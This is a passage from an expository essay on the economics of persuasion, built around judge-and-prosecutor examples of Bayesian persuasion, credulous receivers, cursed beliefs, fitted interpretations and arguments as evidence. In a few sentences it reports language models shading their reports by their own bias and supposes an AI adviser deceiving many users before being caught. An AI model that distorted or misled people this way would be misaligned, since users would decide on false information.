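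Her later self acts rationally by its own standards. Good's theorem still applies to that later self, who does at least as well with the information as without it. The loss falls on her present self, who has to decide whether to listen.

### When listening takes time

In the courtroom, the prosecutor's best scheme leaves the judge with no gain, so any effort she spends reading his report makes her worse off than ignoring it. Suppose she values that effort at two correct verdicts in every 100. If she knew his scheme in advance, she wouldn't read the report. To persuade her to read it, he would have to reduce the number of innocent people convicted from 30 to 28. She would then get 72 verdicts right, just enough to make up for her effort, and he would still win 58 convictions.

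This protection works only if she can judge how useful the report will be before she reads it. If she can judge it only afterward, she may already have spent the time. She may also keep listening because she enjoys the conversation, which can be reasonable if she values the enjoyment but doesn't improve her decisions.

She can also lose by listening to the wrong source. Suppose she has time for either the prosecutor's investigation or the independent forensic test. The test would get her 87 correct verdicts and the investigation only 70. If she chooses the investigation, she gets 17 fewer correct verdicts than she would with the test, though no fewer than she would by relying on her prior. A judge who knew both figures would choose the test. But if the laboratory depended on fees and most other judges switched to free reports from the prosecutor, it might close. She would then lose the better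 source even if she had never listened to the prosecutor. A free AI adviser could harm its users in this way if it replaced newspapers or independent experts who had informed them better.

### When the sender changes what she wants

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot change the receiver's payoffs, and the no-harm theorem needs the same assumption. Suppose a judge faces 100 defendants and believes each has a 30% chance of being guilty. A prosecutor gives a speech that contains no information but makes her care much less about wrongful convictions, so the probability of guilt she requires to convict drops from 50% to 20%. Her belief is still 30%, so she now convicts all 100 defendants instead of acquitting them. The number of correct verdicts falls from 70 to 30, which makes her worse off by her original standards.

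By her new standards, she has done well. A wrongful acquittal now costs her 0.8 and a wrongful conviction 0.2, so acquitting everyone would cost her 24, while convicting everyone costs her only 14. If asked, she would say she was glad she had listened. So we can't measure the harm by asking her afterward, and we need some reason to prefer one set of standards to the other. Her new standards aren't necessarily worse, since people sometimes change their values after a conversation for good reasons.

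No sender can raise a correct Bayesian's belief on average, but this limit doesn't apply to changes in her preferences. A sender who can change what people want could lower every judge's threshold for convicting without revealing anything about the defendants. A judge who foresaw this might refuse to hear the speech, because she would expect listening to make her worse off by her present standards.

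## What happens when the receiver is wrong about the sender?

The guarantee that listening does no harm on average holds only if the receiver knows how the sender behaves. Take the judge again, with her 30% prior and her 50% threshold, and suppose she has only the prosecutor's word to go on. He knows the truth. With probability $h$ he is honest and reports it, and otherwise he says "guilty" whatever the truth is. When he says "guilty", Bayes' rule gives

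$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{“guilty”})=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7(1-h)},$$

which is at least one half when $h$ is at least 4/7. A judge who believes $h$ is that high will convict on his word.

How well she does depends on the true $h$. She convicts all the guilty defendants, and she acquits the innocent ones only when he is honest about them, so her share of correct verdicts is $0.3+0.7h$. Out of 100 defendants:

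| True value of $h$ | Correct verdicts if she trusts him | Correct verdicts if she ignores him |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 70 |
| 4/7 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 86 | 70 |
| 1 | 100 | 70 |

Suppose she believes $h$ is 0.8 when it is really 0.2. After he says "guilty", she puts the probability of guilt at 68%, although only 35% of the people he accuses are guilty. Her average belief in guilt rises from 30% to 59%, which couldn't happen if she had the right value of $h$. She gets 44 verdicts out of 100 right, 26 fewer than if she had ignored him.

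She also gets fewer verdicts right if she trusts too little. If $h$ is 0.8 and she believes it is 0.5, she acquits everyone and gets 70 verdicts right instead of 86. But she would also get 70 right if the prosecutor had never spoken, whereas trusting a pure liar gets her 40 fewer than that.

She doesn't have to know whether a particular prosecutor is a liar. If 70% of prosecutors are always honest and the rest always say "guilty", and she knows this, she can treat $h$ as 0.7. She will do badly with the liars but average 79 correct verdicts over all the prosecutors she might meet. The harm comes from misjudging how honest prosecutors are overall. The buyer who saw three passes and didn't know the seller had run twenty tests made a similar mistake, even though the seller never lied.

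A judge who hears many cases may notice the mistake, because the prosecutor should call about 44 in 100 defendants guilty at $h=0.8$ but about 86 in 100 at $h=0.2$. Someone who asks for advice only once can't compare these rates.

### Credulous receivers

In an ordinary cheap-talk equilibrium, a biased sender's messages are vague, but they don't mislead the receiver on average. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) showed how this changes when some receivers take the sender's words literally.

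Suppose an analyst knows that a share is worth $x$ and wants investors' average estimate to be $x+b$. A fraction $\alpha$ of investors are naive and believe whatever figure he gives. The others are sophisticated and work out the truth from his strategy. If he says $m$, the average estimate is $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha m$, so he gets exactly what he wants by saying

$$m=x+\frac{b}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a share is worth 100 and the sender wants investors' average estimate to be 105. He says 110 if half the investors are naive, and 150 if only a tenth are. Sophisticated investors correct for the inflation and arrive at 100 in both cases. Naive investors believe him, so their estimates are off by 10 in the first case and 50 in the second. When fewer investors are naive, he has to mislead each of them more to move the average by the same amount.

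Naive investors thus make the sophisticated ones better informed. If everyone were sophisticated, the analyst could communicate only in broad intervals, as the engineer did. When some investors are naive, he has a reason to limit his exaggeration, since a figure above 150 would push the average too high. Anyone who knows how to decode his exact figure can then learn from it.

Discounting what the analyst says doesn't necessarily protect a naive investor. Kartik and colleagues allow for receivers who suspect exaggeration but don't work out its true size. If every naive investor in the example subtracts 20 from the analyst's figure, the analyst raises the figure by 20, and the investors' estimates are as wrong as before.

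Full revelation requires that the state have no upper limit. On a bounded scale, the sender eventually runs out of higher claims to make, and the equilibrium reveals the truth only up to some threshold below the top. With a single receiver, a fully revealing equilibrium with inflated claims exists if the sender believes there is even a small probability that she is naive, whether or not she is.

The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested tended to report the state plus their own bias, as the analyst would if $\alpha$ were 1 and the whole audience were naive. A system that could recognize naive users and talk to them separately would also need to inflate its claims to them only by $b$. Naive investors would then be wrong by 5 instead of 50, but sophisticated ones could no longer decode the precise figure.

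Kartik and colleagues argue that a law requiring banks to separate their analysts from their investment bankers could protect naive clients. If every client were sophisticated, a bank would gain from the separation anyway, because less bias would make its analysts more informative. If some clients are naive, the bank may prefer to keep the conflict of interest.

### Reading too little into what others do

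A buyer may know how often sellers agree to a price but not consider why they agree. Eyster and Rabin (2005) model this mistake in *Cursed Equilibrium*. Their players correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, in which the winner tends to overpay because she doesn't consider that the other bidders' low bids reflect bad news about the object.

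In Eyster and Rabin's main illustration, a used car has a fixed price of $1,000. Half of all cars are worthless to everyone, and the rest are worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which kind he has, so he agrees to sell only if the car is worthless, and a rational buyer refuses. Eyster and Rabin measure the buyer's mistake by a number $\chi$ between 0 and 1. The buyer believes that with probability $\chi$ the seller agrees half the time regardless of the car's quality, so she thinks that a car for sale is good with probability $\chi/2$ and values it at $1{,}500\chi$ dollars. If $\chi$ is above 2/3, she agrees to buy, and she pays $1,000 for a worthless car whenever the seller also agrees.

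The same mistake leads receivers to infer too little from silence. Eyster and Rabin consider politicians who can reveal or conceal their past indiscretions. If voters were rational, unraveling would lead every politician to reveal the truth. Cursed voters think even good candidates might keep quiet, so politicians with moderately bad secrets can conceal them.

A cursed player's belief is a weighted average of the correct posterior, with weight $1-\chi$, and the prior, with weight $\chi$. Suppose the buyer facing the seller with five possible qualities believes any proof she sees but is half cursed about silence ($\chi = 1/2$). If sellers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, their products are worth 1.5 on average. The buyer's estimate is halfway between 1.5 and her prior of 3, so she pays 2.25. At that price, the seller with a 2 prefers to stay silent and the seller with a 3 prefers to prove his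 quality. The buyer therefore overpays by 0.75 on average when the seller is silent.

Cursed buyers can also be too cautious. They don't fully appreciate that a seller who holds out for a high price may have a good product, so they may miss purchases that would have benefited them. A conversation gives them more chances to misread what the other side does. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the theory to games with several stages.

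### Different priors

In another 2016 article, Alonso and Câmara extended Bayesian persuasion to a sender and a receiver who start from different priors. Disagreement gives the sender new reasons to communicate. If he thinks the receiver's prior probability of guilt is too low, he expects an honest test to raise her belief on average, so he may want her to see it even if he would gain nothing from it under a shared prior.

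A receiver with the wrong prior can do worse by listening to the sender than by ignoring him, even if she knows his scheme exactly. Suppose the judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty when only 10% are, and the prosecutor knows this. He runs the investigation designed for a 30% prior, which reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. She convicts after every "guilty" report, so out of 100 defendants she convicts about 49 and gets about 61 verdicts right. She would have got 90 right by acquitting everyone. If 60% of defendants were guilty instead, she would get about 83 verdicts right by following the same investigation and only 40 by acquitting everyone. Compared with acquitting everyone, following this investigation hurts her when she overestimates the probability of guilt, which is the error that suits the prosecutor, and helps her when she underestimates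 it.

The judge can't detect the problem by examining her own reasoning, because under her own prior, listening leaves her no worse off. Only someone with a better estimate of how many defendants are guilty could tell her otherwise.

Different priors also make it hard to persuade a crowd with one message. *Over-Persuasion and Mechanism Design* (Zhang, 2023) cites an experiment on the belief that flu vaccines cause flu. The correction worked, but some participants became less willing to be vaccinated. Zhang suggests that information that reassures people with one worry may alarm people with another.

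In Zhang's main example, a house costs $1.2 million and is worth either $1.3 million or $1 million. A buyer will purchase it only if she is at least two-thirds sure it is worth the higher amount. One type of buyer starts out 58% sure and the other 75% sure, and the owner doesn't know which he faces. The confident buyer would purchase with no further information, so the owner must not publish anything that could put her off. The best report that meets this constraint persuades the doubtful buyer only 55% of the time. If the owner knew the buyers' types and could speak to each privately, he could tell the confident buyer nothing and give the doubtful one a report that would persuade her 87.5% of the time.

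### Which mistakes are harmless?

The argument that underreaction is harmless in the model of Pan and colleagues requires only that the receiver's belief stay between the prior and the correct posterior. It therefore also applies to a receiver who moves most of the way to the correct posterior after some messages and hardly at all after others.

A cursed buyer's beliefs also lie between the prior and the correct posterior, yet she loses money. The difference is that in Pan and colleagues' model, the receiver chooses among fixed options and the sender controls only the evidence. The car seller also decides whether the sale happens, so the buyer never gets to buy an average car for $1,000. In the silence example, the price rises with the buyer's estimate. Underreaction protects people from being talked into a bad choice, but not when the other side can change the terms of the deal.

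Whether a receiver who underreacts benefits from a sender who knows it depends on the case. Pan and colleagues give an example that we can read as an investment with a 10% chance of success. The receiver can invest nothing, make a small investment that gains 4 or loses 1, or make a large one that gains 54 or loses 51. The sender earns 2 from a small investment and 10 from a large one. A sender who thinks she is a correct Bayesian will design evidence that sometimes raises the probability of success to 50%, enough for the large investment. The results depend on how far she moves toward the correct posterior:

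| Fraction of the way she moves | Her payoff if the sender thinks she is Bayesian | Her payoff if he knows how she updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

If she moves only a fifth of the way, that evidence leaves her at 18%, which is too low even for a small investment. A sender who knows this strengthens the evidence, and she benefits. If she moves a third of the way, the original evidence is more than enough for a small investment. A sender who knows this weakens it until it is just enough, and she loses a little.

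A judge who reacts too strongly to evidence loses the protection. If her belief moves one and a half times as far from her prior as it should, evidence that justifies a 43% probability of guilt brings her to 50%. The prosecutor's best scheme can be found from the same kind of graph as before, with the step at 43% instead of 50%. He wins 69 convictions in 100 cases, and she gets 61 verdicts right instead of 70.

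Other mistakes lead the receiver to a belief that Bayes' rule wouldn't produce. Once people see evidence about a case, they often neglect the base rate, which here is how common guilt is among defendants. In an extreme version, the judge treats guilt and innocence as equally likely as soon as she hears anything. The prosecutor can then call every defendant guilty. His statement carries no information, but it raises her belief in the defendant's guilt from 30% to 50%, so she convicts all 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty.

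In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2022), Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang studied receivers who make systematic errors in updating. In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, Chen and Lin (2023) consider a receiver who knows the signaling scheme, but whom such errors may lead to choose any action with an expected payoff within $\gamma$ of the best. They show that if $\gamma$ is small and each action is the only best one in some state, the most the sender can achieve is close to what he would get from a perfectly rational receiver, whether the errors help or hurt the sender.

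Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.04 in the courtroom example. The judge may then convict at any probability of guilt from 48% upward and may acquit at any probability up to 52%. The prosecutor can win 62.5% of cases if her errors favor him and nearly 57.7% if they go against him. When they favor him, she may reach only 67.5 correct verdicts in 100, slightly fewer than if she had relied on her prior alone. The shortfall can never exceed $\gamma$, because her best reply does at least as well as ignoring him, and her actual choice is within $\gamma$ of her best reply.

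Chen and Lin show that a receiver whose posterior is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ chooses an action within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. If the judge's estimates are within 2 percentage points of the correct ones, she loses at most 4 verdicts in 100. The result is of little use to a receiver who has badly misjudged the sender. The judge who thought $h$ was 0.8 when it was 0.2 was wrong by 33 points, so the bound allows her to lose up to 67 verdicts in 100.

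### Learning from past results

A receiver who doesn't know the sender's strategy could try to learn it from experience. Chen and Lin find that a sender can do almost as well against a receiver who uses a standard learning algorithm as in ordinary Bayesian persuasion, and in one example does much better. Lin and Chen's *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) extends the analysis to a wider class of problems by treating a learner's choices as approximate best replies.

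A sender can exploit a receiver who learns by a simple rule. Suppose the judge finds out the truth after each verdict, and follows the prosecutor as long as the prosecutor's reports have been right more often than acquitting everyone would have been. The prosecutor is honest for the first 100 cases, so he is right 100 times, while acquitting everyone would have been right about 70 times. He then says "guilty" about everyone. His lead of 30 shrinks by 0.4 per case on average, so it lasts for about 75 more cases. Over all 175 cases he wins about 105 convictions, or 60%, the same share as with the best committed scheme, although nothing bound him to a rule.

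The judge ends up no better or worse off in this example, with 70% of her verdicts right. The bad verdicts in the second stretch cancel the good ones in the first, but only because every case matters equally. If the prosecutor can be honest about shoplifters and lie about one murder suspect, the judge will get nearly all her verdicts right but may still be much worse off.

In Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend who shares her interests or an enemy who opposes them. An enemy may tell the truth for a while so that she will believe him later, when more is at stake. Once he deceives her and she finds out, he loses his credibility.

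If the judge trusts the prosecutor until she catches him lying, we can easily calculate when he gains by lying. An honest prosecutor wins a conviction in 30% of cases. If he lies about an innocent defendant, he gains one conviction now but loses an average of 0.3 for each case still to come, so he will stay honest as long as at least four ordinary cases remain. If a conviction in one special case is worth 50 ordinary ones to him, he will lie in that case unless at least 167 ordinary cases remain. He loses nothing by lying about a case if the truth about it will never come out.

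Past honesty is therefore weak evidence about the case a sender cares about most. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the prosecutor is always honest, a 40% chance that he says "guilty" about everyone, and a 10% chance that he is a patient liar, who tells the truth in small cases and says "guilty" in an important one. She then sees him report correctly in five small cases. A prosecutor who accused everyone would be right every time only if all five defendants were guilty, which has a 0.2% chance of happening. She can practically rule out that type, so her probability that he is always honest rises to 83%. It is still 83% after a thousand correct reports in small cases, because a patient liar would have the same record.

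A judge who minds both errors equally needs only 4/7, so 83% is enough. The judge who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal needs more than 95%, and no number of small cases will raise the figure that high. A person is in the same position if they rely on an AI system for everyday questions, find it accurate, and then ask it about a decision that matters far more.

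An AI system that advises millions of people has more to lose from a lie than a single prosecutor does, if its users share what they discover, because a lie to one user could make all the others distrust it. But it could also deceive many users at once, before any of them found out.

Past cases are better evidence if the sender had as much to gain from lying then as now. If a patient liar would have lied in cases as important as the present one, three correct reports from such cases would raise the judge's probability that the prosecutor is always honest from 50% to 97%. That is enough even for the cautious judge, unless the liar was waiting for a more important case.

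## Can a sender persuade by supplying an interpretation or an argument instead of facts?

A sender can mislead a receiver who already has all the facts, without lying about any of them. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, everyone sees the same data, and the sender only proposes an interpretation, which specifies how likely the data would be in each possible state of the world. The receiver starts with a default interpretation and switches to the sender's if it makes the data at least as likely as hers does. She then updates by Bayes' rule, as if the interpretation she has adopted were certainly true.

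### A record with a turning point

In their main example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. Suppose his chance of success, $\theta$, was in fact the same each time, and the investor initially thinks every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of this exact record is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,\theta^3\,d\theta=\frac{1}{60},$$

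and she should put the chance that his next startup succeeds at 4/7, or 57%.

A sender who wants the investor to invest says that the entrepreneur changed after his second failure. On this interpretation, the last three startups have a new success rate, which is again equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The two failures then have a probability of 1/3 and the three successes 1/4, so the whole record has a probability of 1/12, five times as high as under a constant rate. The investor therefore adopts the sender's interpretation, disregards the failures and puts the chance of another success at 80%.

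The factor of five is misleading because the sender chose the turning point after seeing the record. He could have put it in any of four places:

| Turning point | Probability of the record | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|
| After the first startup | 1/40 | 67% |
| After the second | 1/12 | 80% |
| After the third | 1/36 | 75% |
| After the fourth | 1/60 | 67% |

If the investor had no reason beforehand to expect one turning point over another, she should average the four probabilities to judge the claim that he changed at some point. The average is about 0.038, which is only 2.3 times the probability under a constant rate. Her estimate for the next startup should also depend on how often she thinks entrepreneurs change. It should be 70% if she thinks half of them do and 61% if she thinks one in ten do.

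The sender won't always get such a convenient record. With five startups and a constant success rate, 30% of the time he can find a turning point that both fits the record better than the truth does and raises her estimate. If she believes him whenever he does, her estimate averages 56% over all possible records, while a Bayesian who stuck to the true interpretation would average 50%.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers don't come up with interpretations themselves, so receivers can't make this correction. They compare receivers to a comedian's audience, who can tell whether a joke is funny but couldn't have written it. To average over four turning points, the investor would have to think of the three that the sender didn't mention.

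Their real-world example is *Good to Great*, a popular management book by Jim Collins. Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years after an ordinary period, then looked for what set them apart. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the companies' returns are eight times as likely if their average return changed at a turning point as if it stayed constant. But in the nearly 20 years after the book came out, the companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, the turning point fits 25% worse than the constant average.

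New data can therefore expose a bad interpretation, provided the sender can't revise it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that by the time Collins published *How the Mighty Fall*, he was promoting a new interpretation, in which the companies had become great and then declined.

### How far an interpretation can move a belief

The sender faces a trade-off, because an interpretation that makes the data unsurprising also gives the receiver little reason to change her mind. Suppose an interpretation gives the data an overall probability of $F$. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's posterior for a state is her prior times the probability of the data in that state, divided by $F$. The probability of the data in that state can't be more than 1, so

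$$\text{posterior}\le\frac{\text{prior}}{F}.$$

The sender's interpretation has to fit the data at least as well as the receiver's default interpretation does. So the sender can't raise the receiver's posterior above her prior divided by the probability of the data under her default interpretation.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with Pat, who thinks 20% of investment funds are good. He believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones had high returns last year, which makes 35% of all funds. If a fund had high returns, he is 43% sure it is good, and he needs to be 50% sure to invest. A broker might claim that every good fund had high returns and no bad fund did. But then only 20% of funds would have had high returns, so Pat's own view fits better and he rejects the broker's. A more modest claim can raise Pat's confidence to 0.2/0.35, or 57%, which is enough for him to invest.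 If Pat thought only 10% of funds were good, no interpretation would get him to invest.

The same limit protects the judge if she knows the error rates of the forensic test from the first section. With a 30% prior probability of guilt, she expects no match in 69% of cases. After a non-match, the prosecutor can't raise her probability of guilt above 0.3/0.69, or 43%, however he explains the result. This is below the 50% she needs to convict, so she acquits.

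The protection is much weaker when the data are unlikely under any explanation the receiver has. The entrepreneur's exact record had a probability of only 1/60 even under the true interpretation. An investor willing to consider any interpretation might therefore accept that people in the top sixtieth of ability always have exactly this record and that nobody else does. This claim is absurd, but it fits the record as well as the true interpretation does, and it would raise her estimate for the next startup to 99%.

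So people are easiest to mislead when they have trouble explaining what they see, or when they will consider many explanations. Random data make this worse, because even the correct explanation leaves most of the detail unexplained. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give stock-market charts as an example. In January 2019, one analyst used a chart of Amazon's share price to recommend buying, and another used the same price data to recommend selling.

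More data can help the receiver by limiting the interpretations a sender can offer, but data open to many interpretations can help the sender. Supporters and opponents can read a US presidential candidate's long career in many ways, but neither can explain away the fact that a candidate is 29 and therefore ineligible.

### Competing interpretations

Suppose one sender wants the investor to be optimistic about the entrepreneur and another wants her to be pessimistic. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that if she is open to any interpretation, she ends up at her prior of 50%. Whenever one sender moves her away from the prior, the other can reply that the entrepreneur's record was bound to happen whatever the entrepreneur's ability. No interpretation fits the record better than this one, and if she accepts it, she learns nothing about the entrepreneur's ability from the record.

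By the same argument, a juror facing two skilled lawyers reaches the verdict she would have reached without any of the evidence that is open to interpretation, though facts that both sides have to accept can still affect her decision. Competition keeps either lawyer from misleading her with the ambiguous evidence, but she also learns nothing from it.

Adding someone who states the true interpretation doesn't help much. The optimistic sender can still get the investor to 99%, because his interpretation fits the record as well as the true one does. An adviser who cares only that she reaches the right estimate can protect her better by overfitting. He can offer a false interpretation that implies 57%, as the true one does, but fits the record 29 times better. The optimistic sender can then get her to at most 76%. An adviser who gives only accurate explanations is therefore at a disadvantage.

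In a later working paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam study people who exchange interpretations with others in their network and adopt whichever best explains the data. In many networks, these exchanges move people's beliefs back toward their priors.

A receiver could accept a biased sender's interpretation only if it fits the data much better than her own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that this tends to make her less responsive to all data, including data that should change her mind, and that senders can still mislead her. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) considers a stricter standard for claims about cause and effect, under which sophisticated receivers accept that one thing causes another only if the data rule out every other possibility, including that the second causes the first. A sender can meet this standard only by disclosing enough variables to exclude the alternatives.

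### Interpretations given in advance

Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, shows that a receiver can't fully guard against interpretations fitted to the data by insisting on hearing them before the data arrive, if the sender can offer more than one.

In her example, a politician wants voters to regard him as the legitimate winner of an election whatever the official result. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 70% chance that he will really win. Before the vote, the voter hears two accounts of the electoral system. In one, the official result is correct 99% of the time. In the other, officials have rigged the election and are 99% likely to declare him the loser however people vote.

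If the officials declare him the winner, the first account fits much better, and she becomes almost certain that he really won. If they declare him the loser, the first account gives that result a probability of 30% and the second gives it 99%. She adopts the second account, decides the result means nothing, and still thinks there is a 70% chance that he really won. If the count is in fact 99% accurate, her average belief that he won rises from 70% to 91%.

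The judge is vulnerable to the same trick if she doesn't know the test's error rates. Before the test, the prosecutor could give her two readings of it:

- Every guilty person matches, and so do 3/7 of innocent people.
- No guilty person matches, because guilty people take precautions, and 3/7 of innocent people don't match either.

The first reading gives a match a probability of 60% and the second gives it 40%, so after a match she adopts the first. After a non-match she adopts the second, which gives that result 60% while the first gives it 40%. Either way she puts the probability of guilt at 50%, so she convicts all 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor would win only 60 convictions with the best investigation he could commit to. If she knew the real error rates, she would reject the second reading, because the real rates make a non-match 69% likely and the second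 reading makes it only 60% likely.

Aina derives the exact limit on what a sender can achieve this way. For each possible result, there is a highest probability that an interpretation can give it while still producing the belief the sender wants. He can produce all the beliefs he wants if and only if these maximum probabilities add up to at least 1. An interpretation that raises the judge's belief from 30% to 50% after a result can give that result a probability of at most 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. With two possible results, the total is 1.2, so the sender can raise the belief to 50% whichever result occurs. The highest belief he can produce in both cases is 60%, where the total is exactly 1.

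In a problem with two states and two results, a receiver with a 50% prior has no protection, because the sender can make her believe anything after either result. More possible results also make persuasion easier. If the test had four possible results, the sender could make even the judge with a 30% prior believe anything after each of them.

If the receiver makes the sender commit to one interpretation before the result is known, the sender can no longer raise her belief after every possible result. His interpretation may still be wrong, but if one result would raise her belief, another must lower it.

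### Arguments that add no facts

Some arguments only point out consequences of things the receiver already believes. These arguments have no effect in the standard models, because the receiver already sees everything that follows from her beliefs. Philosophers call this ability logical omniscience, and it would make her certain of every mathematical theorem.

A real juror may know when a train left and when a shop printed a receipt, but not notice that the two times together disprove the defendant's alibi until a lawyer points it out. She may also miss the flaw in a bad argument.

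Such a juror can still treat the fact that she finds an argument convincing as evidence. It should change her odds by the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{I am convinced}\mid\text{the claim is true})}{P(\text{I am convinced}\mid\text{the claim is false})}.$$

Both probabilities depend on the sender's skill as well as her own, and both should include whatever scrutiny she gives the argument. Suppose the prosecutor argues for guilt in every case before a judge with a 30% prior:

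| Chance he convinces her if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Her probability of guilt once convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 56% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 19.8 | 89% |

The prosecutor in the middle row is more persuasive than the one in the top row, but his arguments are almost worthless as evidence because they would have sounded nearly as good if the defendant were innocent. A judge who knows this acquits despite finding the arguments convincing. The prosecutor in the bottom row is just as good at explaining the truth but bad at defending falsehoods. Skill makes arguments almost worthless as evidence only when it makes false claims nearly as convincing as true ones.

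If the judge knows these probabilities, the no-harm theorem applies and listening doesn't hurt her on average. But if she mistakes the prosecutor in the middle row for the one in the top row, she convicts about 96 defendants in 100 and gets only 33 verdicts right. She would have gotten 70 right by ignoring him.

A highly skilled sender's arguments can still be informative if he is reluctant to argue for false claims. Suppose, as in the last section, that the prosecutor is honest with probability $h$ and otherwise always argues for guilt. If the judge has only his word, she convicts only if $h$ is at least 57%. If he also gives an argument, with the probabilities in the middle row, the threshold falls to 55%. His argument therefore adds almost nothing to his word, and her decision still depends on how honest he is. With the probabilities in the top row, a convincing argument would be enough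 for her to convict even if she knew he was never honest.

The receiver could estimate the sender's skill at arguing by asking him to defend false claims on questions where she knows the answer. But if he realized she was testing him, he could argue badly on purpose. She could also ask him to argue both sides of the question she is deciding. If she finds both arguments convincing, neither should change her beliefs much. A later section covers debate between AI systems, in which different senders argue the two sides.

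### Refusing to be convinced

Scott Alexander's blog post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) gives an informal version of this reasoning. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't find employees who would accept the conclusion of a valid argument even when they disliked it. Alexander defends people who don't accept such conclusions. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, as well as the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that if false arguments in a field sound as good to him as true ones, he should ignore both and keep his prior.

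This policy is right when the ratio is close to 1. When the ratio is higher, the policy has a drawback, because the judge would also ignore the useful prosecutor in the top row of the table. Alexander mainly applies it to carefully constructed arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise trusts his own reasoning. An AI that can construct such arguments in every field would make the policy apply far more often.

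### Relying on the difficulty of lying

Arguments are useful evidence if it is harder to make a good case for a false claim than for a true one. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) shows how a receiver can use this difference even when she can't check anything the sender tells her. In the model, the sender is the one who reasons imperfectly. The receiver publishes a set of rules and promises to accept any sender whose answers satisfy them all.

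Suppose a hiring committee wants candidates with consistent preferences among three plans, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It asks each candidate to compare the plans two at a time, and its rules accept only consistent rankings in which $b$ is not in the middle. Three candidates want the job and are willing to lie:

- Alice ranks the plans $a$, $c$, $b$. She tells the truth and passes.
- Bob ranks them $a$, $b$, $c$, which breaks a rule that anyone who likes $a$ best must prefer $c$ to $b$. He changes that one answer and passes.
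- Carol prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, which is inconsistent. The rule she breaks tells her to prefer $a$ to $c$. If she changes that answer, she gets Bob's original ranking, which also fails.

The committee therefore accepts Alice and Bob and rejects Carol, as it wanted, although one of the two it accepts had to lie. This works because candidates start from the truth and make only the changes that the rules suggest. Glazer and Rubinstein characterize when a receiver can achieve her goal this way. In the version where everyone she accepts can pass by telling the truth, the rules must lead undeserving candidates in a circle, from one unacceptable answer to another.

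But as Glazer and Rubinstein point out, a fully rational speaker can always find answers that satisfy the rules, whatever the truth is. Carol only needs to try the eight possible sets of answers, which a computer could do instantly. Even far more complicated rules might not stop a sender with much greater reasoning ability.

The effort of producing a persuasive message matters more generally. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) notes that relatively few theorists have studied this effort, and argues that the computing resources it takes, whether in a brain or a machine, are a key part of it. If false claims take more work to defend than true ones, receivers benefit from that extra work without noticing, and they lose the benefit when the work becomes easy.

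### Proofs that are easy to check

A receiver can fully rely on some arguments without knowing how skilled or honest the sender is, or what he wants. Suppose he claims that 8,633 is not a prime number and gives the factors 89 and 97. Finding them takes some work, but she can multiply them in a minute. If the number were prime, no two smaller whole numbers would multiply to give it, so a false claim could convince her only if she made a mistake herself.

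The receiver's check has to be reliable against a sender who is trying to beat it. Suppose it accepts every valid proof and one in 1,000 flawed ones. If the sender submits the first proof he writes, a pass multiplies the odds in favor of his claim by 1,000. But if he can run the same check in private and try 1,000 different flawed proofs, he has a 63% chance of finding one that passes. A pass then multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. An exact check doesn't have this weakness, and an imperfect one works better if the sender can't predict which steps the receiver will examine.

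A proof also establishes only that the conclusion follows from its premises. The lawyer can show the juror that nobody who caught that train could have been in the shop at the time printed on the receipt. But the defendant may still be telling the truth if the shop's clock was wrong. Most practical questions depend on premises like the accuracy of the clock, which no calculation can settle.

Even if every premise is true, the sender chooses which arguments to present. A receiver who can't work out the consequences of the evidence herself may hear ten valid arguments that point toward guilt and none of those that point toward innocence. The sender has selected these arguments, just as the seller selected passes from his test results. To judge how much weight they deserve, she has to ask how many such arguments the sender could have found if the defendant were innocent.

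## What can a receiver gain by binding itself in advance?

A receiver who can't tell sound arguments from clever ones can still decide in advance how she will respond to them. Only the sender could commit in Bayesian persuasion, but a receiver might also fix a rule, such as acting only on claims she has checked, and let the sender choose his best response to it. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. Kamenica contrasts a mechanism designer, who chooses the game and takes what everyone knows as given, with a Bayesian persuader, who chooses what people know within a given game.

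### What ignoring the sender guarantees

The simplest rule is to ignore everything the sender says. The judge with the 30% prior then acquits every defendant and gets 70 verdicts in 100 right, whoever the prosecutor is. If she can't verify his statements, no other rule guarantees her more, because he might say the same thing in every case. She would then have to treat all the defendants alike, and acquitting them all is the best she could do.

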